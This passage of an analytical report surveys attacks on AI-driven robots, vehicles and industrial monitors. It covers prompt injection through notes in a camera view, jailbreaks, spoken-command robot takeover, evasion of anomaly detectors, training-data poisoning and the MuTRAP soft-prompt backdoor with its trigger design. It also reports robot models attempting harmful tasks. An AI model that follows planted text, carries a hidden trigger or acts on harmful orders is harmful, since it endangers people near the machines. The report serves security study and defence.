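| A new sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| A direct contradiction of the command | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
| An imitation of a system, operator or safety message | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| All notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

Claimed authority made the largest difference, as one would expect if the models cannot verify where a message comes from. Labels never worked, but every version of the command named the correct basket or stated the sorting rule. A vaguer command might give a label more influence.

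More detailed commands did not protect the models. Notes with a new sorting rule never worked when the command only named a basket, but they worked in 38% of trials on Gemini and 20% on GPT-4o when the command spelled out the whole rule. Samarakoon and colleagues say this is because an explicit rule gives the note something to overwrite.

In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, which shows that the model had registered the text. The researchers describe this as conscious compliance, but the data can't support that claim. The answer format put the explanation after the object and basket, so it may be a justification produced after the model had chosen them.

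They also attribute Qwen's low rate to inattention, and say that it complied whenever its explanation mentioned a note. Their figures contradict this. Qwen's explanations mentioned and rejected the note in about a fifth of the failed attacks, or roughly 345 trials, compared with 90 successful attacks. Qwen therefore complied about 21% of the time when its explanation mentioned a note, against about 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. Its explanations often didn't mention the notes, but when they did, Qwen rejected the notes more often than the other two models.

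Three simple countermeasures helped. Telling the models to ignore text in the scene reduced the attacks' success rate to 6.7% on GPT-4o and to 0.3% or less on the others. Asking the model in a separate query whether the plan matched the command reduced the rate to 4.1% or less. Covering all text in the photograph before the model received it stopped every attack. The researchers tried only the original 20 notes against these defences, though, and a robot that has to read medicine labels can't work with the text covered. The arm never moved in these trials, so the study tested only the models' plans.

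### Signs that delay a decision

Text in the scene can also slow a machine down. Researchers at Michigan Technological University developed signs that make a vision-language model produce a very long chain of reasoning before it answers (Help Net Security, *An AI overthinking attack can tie a robot up*, 2026). The longest delays exceeded a minute. Random paragraphs had almost no effect, so the attacker has to search for suitable text.

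The slowdown was largest, nearly sevenfold, on Gemma3, which is closely related to the model the researchers used to develop the signs, so other models may be less affected. A robot that stands still while it waits for the model's answer loses time, but one that continues its last movement could hit something.

### Spoken commands and full control of the robot

Many robots with language models also accept speech, so an attacker can use spoken commands instead of a sign. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* reports that in a controlled demonstration in December 2025, researchers took over a commercially available humanoid robot using only spoken commands. The robot then passed the attack over short-range radio to a second robot that was not connected to the network. After another command, the robot walked up to a mannequin and struck it.

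In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao report that they used prompt injection against the AI agent in robots from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree to run their own programs with full administrator rights. The language model in such a robot can do more than choose movements, because it is connected to software that can change the robot's computer. An attacker with administrator rights no longer depends on the model's answers and may be able to switch off any speed limit enforced by software on the same computer.

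A machine's own user can also redirect it. Researchers have jailbroken language models in robots by wording requests so that the model accepts tasks it would normally refuse. If someone has already planted a backdoor in the planning model, as in the MuTRAP attack, a trigger word in an ordinary request can be enough to redirect the machine.

### When the camera hides the danger

A model can only refuse a dangerous task if it can recognise the danger. Robocurve, a company that evaluates robot safety, ran an experiment called RoboSpoof to test how much this recognition depends on the camera image. The experiment covered two models from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google, according to Arab 48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026). Each model controlled two robot arms using three low-resolution cameras. The researchers told the models to carry out five dangerous tasks, including stabbing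 a baby doll, pouring water into a toaster and mixing two hazardous chemicals.

The researchers ran every task with the original images, blurred images, and images an AI program had altered to look harmless. In the altered images, the doll became an apple, the toaster became a pot, and the chemicals had soft drink labels. Each model repeated each task 12 times with each type of image, for a total of 300 trials per type. ASCII's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) gives the number of trials in which the models attempted the task.

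| Images | Attempts out of 300 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81 | 27% |
| Blurred | 263 | 88% |
| Altered | 291 | 97% |

The 97% result is the least surprising, because cutting an apple is a normal request and a person who saw only the altered image would probably agree to it too. An attacker would also need access to the camera's data to replace a doll with an apple in every image. The blurred images are more worrying because anyone can smear a lens, and dirt can have the same effect without an attacker. A cautiously designed system would request a clearer view before using a knife on an object it could not identify.

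The operator's order was dangerous from the start, and the images only removed the reason to refuse it, so none of this is prompt injection. The experiment also counted attempts, whether or not the arms completed the task.

The 27% for clear images depends heavily on the tasks and models chosen. In September 2026 Robocurve had published RoboHarm, a similar test without altered images, which Tom's Hardware describes in detail in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 158 of 160 dangerous tasks that did not involve the doll. Fable refused to stab the doll in all 20 trials, while Astra never refused. Astra completed 60 of the 97 tasks it attempted, and Fable completed 34 of 80.

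Robocurve is a public benefit corporation with a company page at the start-up investor Y Combinator. It gains from results that make robot testing look necessary, which is a reason to want someone independent to repeat the trials. In its favour, it published all 300 RoboHarm trials with logs and video.

Robots run by language models can also behave unsafely without any attack. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, compared how five Claude models responded to everyday situations in writing and when controlling a simulated robot. The written answers were almost always safe. In the simulation, the models often failed to understand their surroundings, and one, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates are a poor guide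 to daily use. But the results show that manufacturers cannot assume a model will behave safely in a robot just because it refuses harmful requests in a chat window.

### How far does this apply to machines in use?

Prompt injection can move a machine only if a language model's output influences its motion. Several commercial robots met this condition to some degree by 2024. *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, from Penn's ASSET Center, lists Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot, which can work as a tour guide, along with Figure's humanoids and Unitree's Go2 robot dog, all linked to ChatGPT. Burbano and colleagues report that several commercial drone controllers also let users connect a general-purpose model.

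The evidence for cars is much weaker. None of these studies tested a production car, and DriveLM with an off-the-shelf model is a research system. A conventional sign detector can't follow a written sentence, because it only chooses from a fixed list of signs. A language model that answers passengers' questions can steer the car only if its output also reaches the planning software. Outsiders usually can't tell whether it does, so the manufacturer would have to disclose this.

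The age of the tested models is also a limitation. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may reject written notes more often. Robocurve tested much newer models but did not show them written instructions, so its results neither confirm this nor rule it out.

In many robots, the language model sends instructions to other software, which controls the motors. Anthropic found that current language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a previously trained controller. Such a controller keeps a robot balanced and its movements smooth, but does not check whether the task makes sense. In Robocurve's RoboHarm test, the two general-purpose models set arm positions directly through software commands, with even less software between them and the motors.

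Limits on a robot's speed and force don't prevent an attacker from redirecting it. In an example from the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a robot stays within these limits but still carries a cup to a destination chosen by the attacker. Software that checks a plan before the robot carries it out could catch such an error, but according to the survey, this check can also fail if it relies on an incorrect description of the scene.

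Safeguards can protect people from injury without understanding the machine's task. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* argues for a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, both independent of the AI model. By the same logic, a drone could use a distance sensor to reject a roof covered in debris, even if a sign on the roof misleads the language model. Given the Unitree results, such a check has to run on hardware that the language model cannot reprogram, or an attacker who gains control of the robot's computer can remove it.

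## What can go wrong when AI inspects products and monitors industrial processes?

Factory models that advise staff rather than control machinery have three main uses. Visual inspection models detect defects in pictures of products, failure prediction models estimate how long a machine will keep working, and process monitoring models detect unusual combinations of levels, flows and pressures. The table lists typical consequences of errors and what an attacker would need access to.

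| Use | Cost of a missed fault | Cost of a false alarm | What an attacker must reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | A defective part reaches a customer and may injure someone | Staff scrap a good part or inspect it again | The part, the lens or the lighting; the camera's data; the training images |
| Failure prediction | A machine breaks down during use | Staff stop a healthy machine and replace good components | The sensor readings, or documents that a maintenance program consults |
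| Process monitoring | A tank overflows, a pump runs dry or an intruder goes unnoticed | Staff interrupt production or start to ignore alarms | The network between the plant's controllers and the monitoring computer, or stored training data |

False alarms matter for security as well as cost. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) reports that nuisance alarms are the reason operators switch off systems that monitor the condition of machines. An attacker could therefore cause false alarms until operators disable the monitor.

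### From sensor readings to an alarm

Developers often train process monitors only on data from normal operation, because it is easy to record and staging attacks could damage the plant. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) attacked a common type of these monitors, the reconstruction-based detector, in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*.

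The detector's neural network receives the current readings from all *n* sensors, along with some earlier ones. For each current reading *sᵢ* it outputs a value *oᵢ*, its reconstruction of what that sensor should show. Training keeps the differences small for normal data, so an unfamiliar combination of readings usually produces larger ones. The software then averages the squared differences:

*ε* = (1/*n*) · Σ (*sᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

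The detector raises an alarm if the error *ε* exceeds a threshold *θ*. The designers set *θ* so that 99.5% of the errors in the training data fall below it. With one set of readings per second, the remaining 0.5% would cause 432 false alarms a day. The detector therefore compares *θ* with the average of *ε* over a longer period, such as 60 seconds.

### Why a false water level contradicts other readings

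Physical laws link the sensor readings in a plant, which limits what an attacker can falsify unnoticed. Suppose a tank has a floor area of 2 m², with water flowing in at 0.6 m³ per minute and out at 0.4 m³ per minute. The tank gains 0.2 m³ per minute, so the level rises by 0.1 m per minute. To hide an overflow, an attacker replaces the level reading with a constant value. After five minutes, the flow readings imply a rise of 0.5 m that the level reading does not show.

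The attacker can remove this contradiction by also reporting an outflow of 0.6 m³ per minute. But if the water flows into a second tank, the sensor at that tank's inlet still shows 0.4 m³ per minute, so the attacker has to falsify that reading too. Each false reading can require another, until the attacker controls every sensor that could expose the change.

An attacker can hide changes that fall within the measurement error. If each flow meter can be wrong by 0.01 m³ per minute, the net flow is uncertain by up to 0.02 m³ per minute and the rise in level by 0.01 m per minute. This is enough to hide a rise of 60 cm in an hour.

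A contradiction may also have little effect on a detector with many sensors. If the tank is 2 m tall and the software scales all readings to between 0 and 1, an error of 0.5 m becomes 0.25. With three sensors, this adds 0.25²/3, or about 0.021, to *ε*. With 82 sensors, it adds less than 0.001, which may be too little to trigger an alarm.

### Do detectors learn the physics?

Much of the research uses SWaT, a room-sized water treatment plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for security experiments. Its public dataset covers 51 sensors and actuators over 11 days, with 36 attacks during the last four days. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) tested whether four published detectors would notice physically impossible readings. It used data from SWaT, from a SWaT simulator and from BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 variables.

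During each attack in the data, they replaced the real readings with either a constant average or a replay of earlier normal readings. In these tests the attacker controlled all the readings that the detector used. The table gives recall, the share of time steps during attacks that the detector marks as abnormal.

| Detector and data | Readings used | Recall, real readings | Recall, constant values | Recall, replay |
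|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD, SWaT | 1 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Autoregressive model, BATADAL | 1 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Learned rules, BATADAL | 43 | 0.47 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Support vector machine, SWaT simulator | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

PASAD analysed only one level sensor, LIT301, so it could not check a constant level against flow readings. The detector with learned rules did compare sensors, but constant values made the whole plant appear to have stopped. Many of its rules describe what should follow an event, so they no longer applied when there were no events. False values for only 4 of the 43 variables cut its recall to 0.014.

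The support vector machine, a classifier that separates normal from abnormal data, was the only detector to withstand the constant values. It compared the readings of three sensors with one another and with their readings 100 time steps later. Replaying two of the three reduced its recall only to 0.77. But it had an easier task than the others, because its developers had also trained it on abnormal data from the simulator. The original rule-based detector may be stronger than the version tested, because Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild it and could not reproduce its published SWaT results.

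Engineers can also write physical rules themselves. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) reports that in 20 of 35 labelled SWaT attacks, more than 1% of the records broke at least one of nine rules about flows and linked equipment. Records from the other 15 attacks mostly followed the rules, so an alarm based on those rules alone would probably miss these attacks.

### How many sensors does an attacker need?

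Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) read the sensors and switch pumps and valves. They also report the readings to a central computer, where the detector usually runs. An attacker on the network between the PLCs and the central computer can send false readings to the detector while the PLCs still receive the real ones.

Erba and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the false values. In a replay attack, the attacker repeats old readings. In the white-box attack, the attacker finds the sensor with the largest reconstruction error, tries other values from its normal range and repeats this until *ε* falls below *θ*. In the black-box attack, the attacker records normal operation and, without querying the detector, trains a second neural network to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones.

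The experiments used BATADAL and WADI, a real water distribution testbed with 82 sensors. The table gives the detector's recall. "One PLC" means the attacker could falsify only the readings from a single controller.

| What the attacker does | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| No false readings | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All sensors: replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| All sensors: white-box | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All sensors: black-box | 0.14 | 0.31 |
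| One PLC: replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| One PLC: white-box | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| One PLC: black-box | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| One PLC: black-box, seeing only its own readings | 0.39 | 0.45 |

An attacker who controls every sensor reading does not need machine learning, because replaying earlier readings worked at least as well as the other methods. If the attacker controls fewer sensors, replayed values can contradict the real ones, so it becomes worthwhile to compute values that are consistent with them. On the WADI dataset, the white-box attack cut the detector's recall to 0.12 by manipulating only 4 of the 82 sensors.

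Erba and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that a replay is ineffective unless the attacker controls about 95% of the sensors. Through one PLC in BATADAL, a replay was almost as effective as the computed attacks. In another test, on WADI, it noticeably lowered recall when the attacker controlled three or more sensors.

Recall also doesn't measure how many attacks would go unnoticed. If a detector flags 12% of the time steps in a 20-minute attack, an operator could still see an alarm for more than two minutes. One correct detection may be enough to alert the operator, just as one may be enough for a car that keeps a detected stop sign in memory. The recall figures would be more informative alongside the number of attacks that caused no alarm.

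A trial on the running WADI testbed comes closer to this measure. The researchers manipulated the plant in five ways, and the detector flagged four of them. It flagged none when they gave it readings altered by either the white-box or the black-box method. They could change the readings of all 62 sensors in use, and they simulated the false readings rather than breaking into the network. The detector had also raised two ten-minute false alarms in seven hours of normal operation. That rate, about seven a day, could make operators ignore it even without an attacker.

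*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) reports that Zizzo and others hid attacks on the SWaT water treatment testbed by falsifying readings from an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors. The paper also describes an attack that changes only the arrival times of network messages. It leaves every value intact, so checks that the values are physically plausible are not designed to catch it.

Attackers can also include physical limits in their calculations. In *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025) search for the smallest change *δ* to readings *x* that makes a classifier wrong while still satisfying *g*(*x* + *δ*) ≤ *b*, where *g* describes relationships between readings and *b* sets their limits. An attack that breaks a limit counts as a failure even if it fools the classifier. If the attacker doesn't know the relationships, the method can learn them from data. It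 assumes full knowledge of the classifier and direct access to its inputs, so it is better evidence of how physical checks might fail than of how easily an intruder could reach the sensors.

### Attack records in the training data

An attacker who cannot reach live readings may be able to alter stored ones. A detector that learns from normal data will treat an attack as normal if its training set includes records of that attack. Such records can also get in by accident, for example when someone exports the wrong hours from an archive.

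In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors on SWaT. They either added attack records to the normal training data, equal to 1% to 10% of its original size, or added noise to some of the normal records. They measured the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attack records found with the share of alarms that are correct. The table shows six of the detectors. Each detector's lowest score is its clean score minus its largest reported drop.

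| Detector | F1, clean training data | Lowest F1 with contaminated data | Attack records missed with clean training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences (LSTM) | 0.88 | 0.44 | 20% |
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 0.22 | 14% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.20 | 23% |
| Autoencoder for single readings | 0.87 | 0.57 | 20% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.81 | 0.77 | 31% |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 | 42% |

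When randomly chosen attack records made up 1% of the training data, the nearest-neighbour detector's score fell from 0.85 to about 0.34. This detector measures how far a new reading lies from the closest training examples, so a few attack records among those examples can make similar attacks look normal. Principal component analysis and isolation forests summarise the whole dataset, so a few records change them less. But the isolation forest missed 42% of attack records even with clean training data, so its stability is not a strong reason to choose it.

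The test conditions also favoured the attacker. The injected records came from the same attacks as the test records, and because SWaT stores one record per second, some injected records were probably only seconds apart from test records. The results therefore apply best to an attacker who can insert records of the attack they plan to carry out. Ozbek and colleagues did not test whether contamination from one attack hides a different one. One condition favoured the defender: they kept the data for setting the alarm threshold clean, although an intruder with access to the archive might contaminate that data too. Added noise had little effect, but they tried only one noise level.

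Physical rules can filter out contaminated data before training. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, the poisoning was weaker when the attacker had to make poisoned readings obey such rules, but the model still learned the attack. Some detectors, such as those studied in *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), retrain continuously on live data, so an attacker can also try to influence the training data without access to the archive.

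### When 95% accuracy means little

Researchers also use adversarial examples to train detectors. In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) altered SWaT attack records with a white-box method that repeatedly changes the reading with the most influence on a classifier's output. They added 112,480 of these samples to 410,400 normal records and trained three kinds of classifier on the combined data. They report that the trained model detected real attacks with 95% accuracy.

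Their detailed counts, however, show that all three classifiers missed many attack records. Of the 449,919 test records, 88% were normal, so a classifier that never raised an alarm would be 88% accurate. One of the three, a random forest, never raised an alarm and missed all 53,900 attack records. The best classifier missed 19,840, or 37%. The reported recall of 1.0 is the share of normal records correctly identified, because the researchers treated "normal" as the class to be found.

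The study also does not show that the method works on new attacks. Mustafa and colleagues describe the test attacks as unseen, but they made the training samples by altering records from the same dataset. They also say that adversarial samples greatly reduced a detector's performance, but their results tables contain no comparison before and after such an attack.

The choice of dataset affects these results too. Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) compared SWaT, WADI and a third public dataset, HAI, in *Between Zeros and Ones*. The attacks in SWaT typically produced frozen readings, those in WADI repeated patterns, and those in HAI slow drifts and oscillations. A detector that performs well on one dataset may therefore have seen few attacks of the kind found in another. On SWaT, a simple classifier scored 85.4% when it only had to separate attacks from normal operation, but 37.8%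 when it also had to identify the type of behaviour. Operators may need to know the type, since a sudden spike can require an immediate shutdown and a slow drift only a recalibration.

### Hiding a failing engine

Failure prediction often uses a model that estimates remaining useful life, the number of operating cycles before a machine fails. An attacker may want to raise the estimate for a failing machine so that nobody repairs it, or lower it for a healthy one so that the owner pays for unnecessary work. Earlier researchers had shown that a single precomputed change to the sensor readings could shift these estimates for many engines.

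Arunkumar and colleagues studied a system in which a language model reads the estimate, looks up the maintenance procedure and issues a work order. This gives attackers a second method, prompt injection through the manuals that the model retrieves. Even with a prompt written to resist injection, planted text changed the urgency of the work in 29% of cases, and altered sensor readings did so in 54%.

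Their defence uses a rule like the one for the tank. An engine with 80 cycles left should have 79 after the next cycle. A jump to 120 is suspicious, although 120 is an ordinary value for a newer engine and would pass a simple range check. With checks based on this rule, the attacks' success rates fell to 0% for planted text and 12% for altered readings. The 0% follows from the design, because the software calculates the urgency itself and rejects any work order with a different urgency. Planted text can still change other parts of the order, and an attacker can trigger the checks on purpose to overload staff with cases to review.

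The checks can also cause too many false alarms if engineers set them incorrectly. Arunkumar and colleagues first set a threshold for individual time windows, aiming to refer at most 5% of normal windows to a person, but the running system referred 14%. Successive windows overlap almost completely, and one wrongly rejected estimate can lead to more rejections. Setting the threshold on whole engine histories reduced the rate to 2.7% across the full test data. These figures come from C-MAPSS, a public dataset of simulated jet engines.

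### Inspecting products

Visual inspection models are often trained only on pictures of good products, and some detect defects by reconstruction error, as process monitors do. Because defects are rare, even a fairly accurate model produces many false alarms. Suppose a line makes 10,000 castings a day, of which 50 are cracked. A model that misses 10% of cracked castings and rejects 2% of good ones will pass 5 cracked castings and reject 199 good ones. More than 80% of the rejected castings are good, which gives the factory a reason to make the model less sensitive.

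A pattern designed to fool a camera has to work under fewer conditions on a production line than at the roadside, because the camera's distance, angle and lighting hardly change. But a model trained only on good parts may flag a sticker meant to hide a crack as abnormal. Making the system reject good parts is probably easier, since a dirty lens or a moved lamp might be enough.

AI that detects product defects can perform worse when pictures differ from those in standard tests. MVTec, the most widely used public dataset for product inspection, contains pictures of carefully aligned products in controlled conditions. When *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the backgrounds with random textures, the performance of popular detectors fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) found that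 several leading models did significantly worse than older ones on other datasets, which suggests that developers have tuned their models too closely to MVTec.

Neither study involved an attacker or a working production line. Researchers have proposed inspection models, such as *PatchGuard* (2025), that are meant to resist adversarial examples. A factory would still have to test such a model with its own parts, camera and lighting, and those tests should include changes that a worker or supplier could make by hand.

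### Would an intruder bother to fool the detector?

An intruder who can falsify readings inside a plant's network may also be able to open a valve or stop a pump. If so, attacking the process monitor may add little, because the intruder already has a simpler way to do harm. Every attack on a process monitor described here used a dataset, a simulator or a testbed, so none of them shows that real intruders choose to attack these monitors.

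The objection is strongest for fast attacks. If the tank in the example has 1 m of free space, it overflows after ten minutes. A detector that averages over five minutes leaves operators little time to respond, so the attacker gains little by hiding. An attacker has more reason to hide when wearing out a pump or spoiling a product, because that can take weeks and a single alarm could end the attack. Erba and Tippenhauer assume that intruders hide to do more damage over time and to cover their tracks. They cite Stuxnet, malware that altered the speed of nuclear centrifuges while reporting false sensor readings.

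Intruders can therefore realistically aim to hide, but they often won't need to attack the AI model to do so. An intruder who controls every reading can replay old data instead. The computed attacks matter most when the intruder controls only part of the plant, which is more likely where the owner has divided the network into separate zones, as the IEC 62443 security standards recommend.

The objection is also weaker when an attacker doesn't need access to the control network. A supplier can tamper with parts before inspection, and an outsider may be able to plant text in a maintenance manual. In a process plant, equipment that doesn't use the falsified readings can still limit the harm. A float switch wired directly to the inlet valve would stop the tank from overflowing even if the detector raised no alarm.

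## How can software flaws, training data and suppliers compromise a model?

An intruder who can directly operate a factory valve, a car or a robot has little reason to fool the AI that monitors or controls it. Anyone who controls the computer that runs a model can give it false images, replace it with another model, or ignore its output and command the motors directly. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek interfered with the transmission and brakes of a Jeep through its mobile internet connection, without attacking any AI model. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

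An attacker can also tamper with a model before anyone installs it, by altering its training data or its weights (the parameters it has learned).

### The Unitree G1 disclosure

Unitree's G1 is a humanoid robot that weighs about 40 kg and costs around $20,000. On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to gain full administrator rights on its educational version, the G1 EDU. Both flaws are listed in CVE, a public register of software vulnerabilities. An attacker on the same local network can exploit the first without logging in, according to *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency. An attacker within Bluetooth range can exploit the second without pairing a device with the robot, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026).

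Both records cover firmware, the robot's built-in software, up to version 1.5.2. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) gives a narrower range, 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, and reports that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots.

Either flaw gives the attacker control of the computer that runs the camera, speaker and motors. Laflamme, quoted by Paganini (2026) in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, writes that an intruder could replace the robot's image recognition models or plant backdoors in them, tamper with perception and movement, and disable collision detection. Disabling collision detection matters most for safety, because it removes a safeguard that might have kept a fooled model from causing harm.

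The Bluetooth attack also needed a secret key, which Unitree's cloud service gave to any logged-in account without checking whether the account owned the robot. Unitree added this check in July 2026, so an attacker now needs an account linked to the robot or a key obtained earlier. The flaws in the robot itself require new firmware, and on 28 August The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm any version that fixed them. Laflamme has since said that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). This version reportedly blocks the attack, but he has not checked this himself.

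Laflamme also made one compromised G1 attack another over Bluetooth. He tested this on only two robots in one room, and the change to the cloud service stops the attack as he demonstrated it. Paganini writes that any G1 within range was vulnerable, but the official records list only the G1 EDU, which Unitree sells as a separate model.

This was the second such problem in less than a year. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a Bluetooth flaw that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed in September 2025. It affected four Unitree models, including the G1, and attacks exploiting it could also spread from robot to robot.

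Official severity scores are a poor measure of physical danger. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates the Bluetooth flaw 7.7 out of 10. That score reflects the loss of secrecy, integrity and availability on the robot's own computer and counts no effect on anything else, so a flaw in a desktop printer could receive the same score.

### Middleware, updates and cloud services

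The programs in a robot exchange messages, such as camera images or the positions the arm should move to, through middleware. If the middleware accepts messages from any device on the network, an intruder can send them too. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes a flaw of this kind in Unitree's Go2 robot dog. On firmware 1.1.7, middleware messages from an unauthenticated sender could make the robot run any program with administrator rights. A second flaw, in version 1.1.11, let an attacker do the same by altering action programs stored in the phone app. Unitree told Laflamme and a colleague that version 1.1.13 contains the fixes, but one flaw may remain in the educational version, according to *Edward Warchocki to idealny szpieg. Luka pokazuje, jakie ryzyko stwarzają chińskie roboty* (Spider's Web, 2026).

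Access to middleware could also make some attacks on driving models practical. An intruder who can publish false messages could change the reported positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, as Mohan and colleagues did, without using an adversarial patch or a laser.

Attackers can also compromise a robot through its software updates. To prevent this, a manufacturer can sign each update with a private key that never leaves its premises, and the robot can check the signature before installing the update. Encryption alone does not give this protection if attackers can obtain the encryption key. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes this weakness in all of Unitree's products as of 26 February 2026. An outsider could alter an update, and the robot might then accept it, but when the record appeared there was no publicly documented way to insert a malicious package into the update process.

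Flaws in cloud services can expose many machines at once. In a talk for the German hacker association CCC, Qu and colleagues report that a cloud flaw let them take over any Unitree G1 robot connected to the internet. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a similar problem in Shark's robot vacuums, where an attacker could use a digital certificate taken from one vacuum to send commands to others in the same cloud region. The researcher who found the problem tested this on two of his own vacuums. SharkNinja fixed it centrally in July 2026, so owners did not have to install anything.

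Developers also use cloud services to store and run models. *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (The Hacker News, June 2026) describes a flaw that let an outsider take over another customer's model upload and run code on Google's servers. The attacker needed only a Google Cloud project and the victim's project ID, which is often public. Google has fixed the flaw, and the people who found it saw no sign that anyone had exploited it. Some model file formats can contain program code as well as numbers, so just loading a model from an untrusted source can compromise a computer.

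Factory robots have similar weaknesses. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* describes a flaw in the control software of Universal Robots, whose arms often work next to people. An attacker who could reach one network service on the arm's controller could run commands with full rights and no password. The service had to be switched on, and a firewall would normally block access from the internet, so an attack would most likely start from an infected computer in the factory. Version 5.25.1 fixes the flaw, but owners have to install it.

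### How many robot flaws can an attacker exploit from a distance?

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a free database of known flaws in robots, drones and related AI software. Its first analysis, reported by Modern Robotics & A.I., used data up to 16 November and assessed what access an attacker would need for each of 1,134 records. The attacker could work over a network or from nearby, for example by Bluetooth, in 897 of them (79.1%) and would need to touch the hardware in only eight.

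Only 255 of the records are specific to robots, so the 79.1% is not a figure for robots. The group found that an attacker could exploit 167 of these 255 flaws (65.5%) over a network with no login and no action by the user. It found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the remaining robot flaws may have been fixed without a public notice.

The group also judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety. The database covers only flaws that researchers have looked for and published. Researchers may prefer remote flaws because these are more impressive and don't require taking a machine apart. VicOne, which helped build the database, sells security services to robot manufacturers and benefits if the problem looks large. Even so, the proportions are consistent with the cases above, in which attackers mostly got in through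 wireless links, networks and cloud accounts.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

An attacker with no access to the finished machine can still plant a backdoor during training. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this on language models that turn an instruction such as "make coffee" into a list of steps for a robot. Developers often adapt such a model to a kitchen or warehouse with a soft prompt, a short list of learned numbers that goes in front of every instruction. The attacker plants the backdoor in the soft prompt, either by training it or by supplying its training data, and leaves the language model itself unchanged.

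In effect, the attacker solves this problem:

minimise over *P*: E[ *L*(*F*(*P*, *x*), *y*) ] + E[ *L*(*F*(*P*, *x*, *τ*), *y*′) ]

*F* is the language model, *P* the soft prompt, *x* an instruction, *y* the correct plan, *τ* the trigger word and *y*′ the harmful plan. The loss *L* is small when the model produces the intended plan, and E averages over the training examples. The first term trains the model to behave normally without the trigger, and the second trains it to produce the harmful plan when the trigger appears. An ordinary accuracy test uses instructions without the trigger, so it measures only the first term, which the attacker has deliberately kept small.

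The researchers usually poisoned a tenth of the training examples and planted two triggers. Across seven language models, the plan contained every harmful step in 97.3% to 100% of cases when a trigger was present. Without a trigger, the models scored 99.4% to 100% on "clean data accuracy", which measures whether the plan was free of harmful steps but not whether it worked.

The researchers tested whether the plans worked by running six household tasks in a simulator with five of the models. Without a trigger, average success was slightly higher for the models with a backdoor than for the clean ones. On Llama-2-7B, for example, it rose from 68.8% to 70.7%. Individual tasks changed much more. The same model's success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while its success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. With 65 to 128 samples per task, sampling chance is unlikely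 to explain such large differences. But two clean models trained separately might also differ this much, and the researchers did not compare a second clean model. A buyer who receives only the model with the backdoor would also have no clean version to compare it with.

### Could a tester stumble on the trigger?

Al Nahian and colleagues built each trigger from two tokens, the word fragments a language model processes. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, so guessing one particular trigger is almost hopeless. But a model can also respond to words that resemble a trigger or appear in the same position. The researchers measured this for models with 10 and 20 triggers, comparing triggers chosen by rules of thumb from earlier studies with triggers found by a computer search.

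| Triggers | Success rate of the weakest trigger | Clean data accuracy | Other words that set off the harmful plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, rules of thumb | 86.7% | 97.1% | 71.6% |
| 10, computer search | 97.5% | 99.2% | 2.5% |
| 20, rules of thumb | 84.7% | 98.5% | 40.3% |
| 20, computer search | 98.1% | 99.6% | 1.6% |

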